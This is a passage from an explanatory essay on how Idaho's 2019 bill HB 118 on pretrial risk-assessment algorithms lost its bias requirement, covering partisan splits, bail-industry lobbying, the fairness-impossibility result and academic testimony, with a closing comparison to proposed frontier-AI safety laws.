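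### Idaho and the rule on biased algorithms

Well-known research can also fail to shape the law even when legislators have a suitable bill in front of them. In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered HB 118, on algorithms that estimate whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. The original bill required evidence that these tools were free of bias. The subject had been prominent since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed a tool used in Florida and found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled as likely reoffenders.

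Jacobson and colleagues reconstructed the debate from committee hearings and votes. The bill's supporters argued that the algorithms could bring racial bias into decisions about bail. One representative denied that the bias existed. A defence lawyers' association called it theoretical and argued that the real injustice was the existing bail system, which favours people with money. The bill narrowly passed committee.

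Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then stressed instead that nobody could see how much weight an algorithm gave to each factor, and agreed to remove the requirement on bias. The amended bill gave the public access to the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

Politics was one obstacle. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators tended to split by party over arguments about racial bias, but not over arguments about transparency. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by insurance algorithms two years later, but the vote followed party lines and Democrats controlled the legislature. Supporters of HB 118 in Idaho had no such majority.

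The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurance companies, also helped to draft and amend the Idaho bill. Its members lose business if courts use algorithms to release more people without bail, so they gained from any rule that made the algorithms harder to use. They could accept a law without the section on bias. The coalition's director told the committee that transparency was the most important part, whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias.

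The remaining obstacle was technical, and research had helped create it. The company behind the Florida tool replied to ProPublica that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Computer scientists then proved that both sides could be right. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot give scores the same meaning for both groups and also make each kind of mistake equally often in both. A law that only requires a tool to be "free of bias" leaves open which standard it must meet. Idaho's legislators also disputed whether anyone could do the required validation.

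Academic evidence still had some influence. A computer science professor testified and, in Jacobson and colleagues' account, played a key role in the debate. In Colorado in 2022, six academics supported restrictions on facial recognition, and the bill won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had. No academics took part in the insurance hearings, but ten insurance associations did, either opposing the bill or seeking major changes, so the professors' support cannot account for the whole difference in votes.

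The Idaho algorithms were much simpler than frontier AI, but a bill requiring developers to prove that a frontier model is "safe" would face a similar technical problem. Researchers disagree about what such a proof would involve, and opponents could use that disagreement to argue for disclosure instead.
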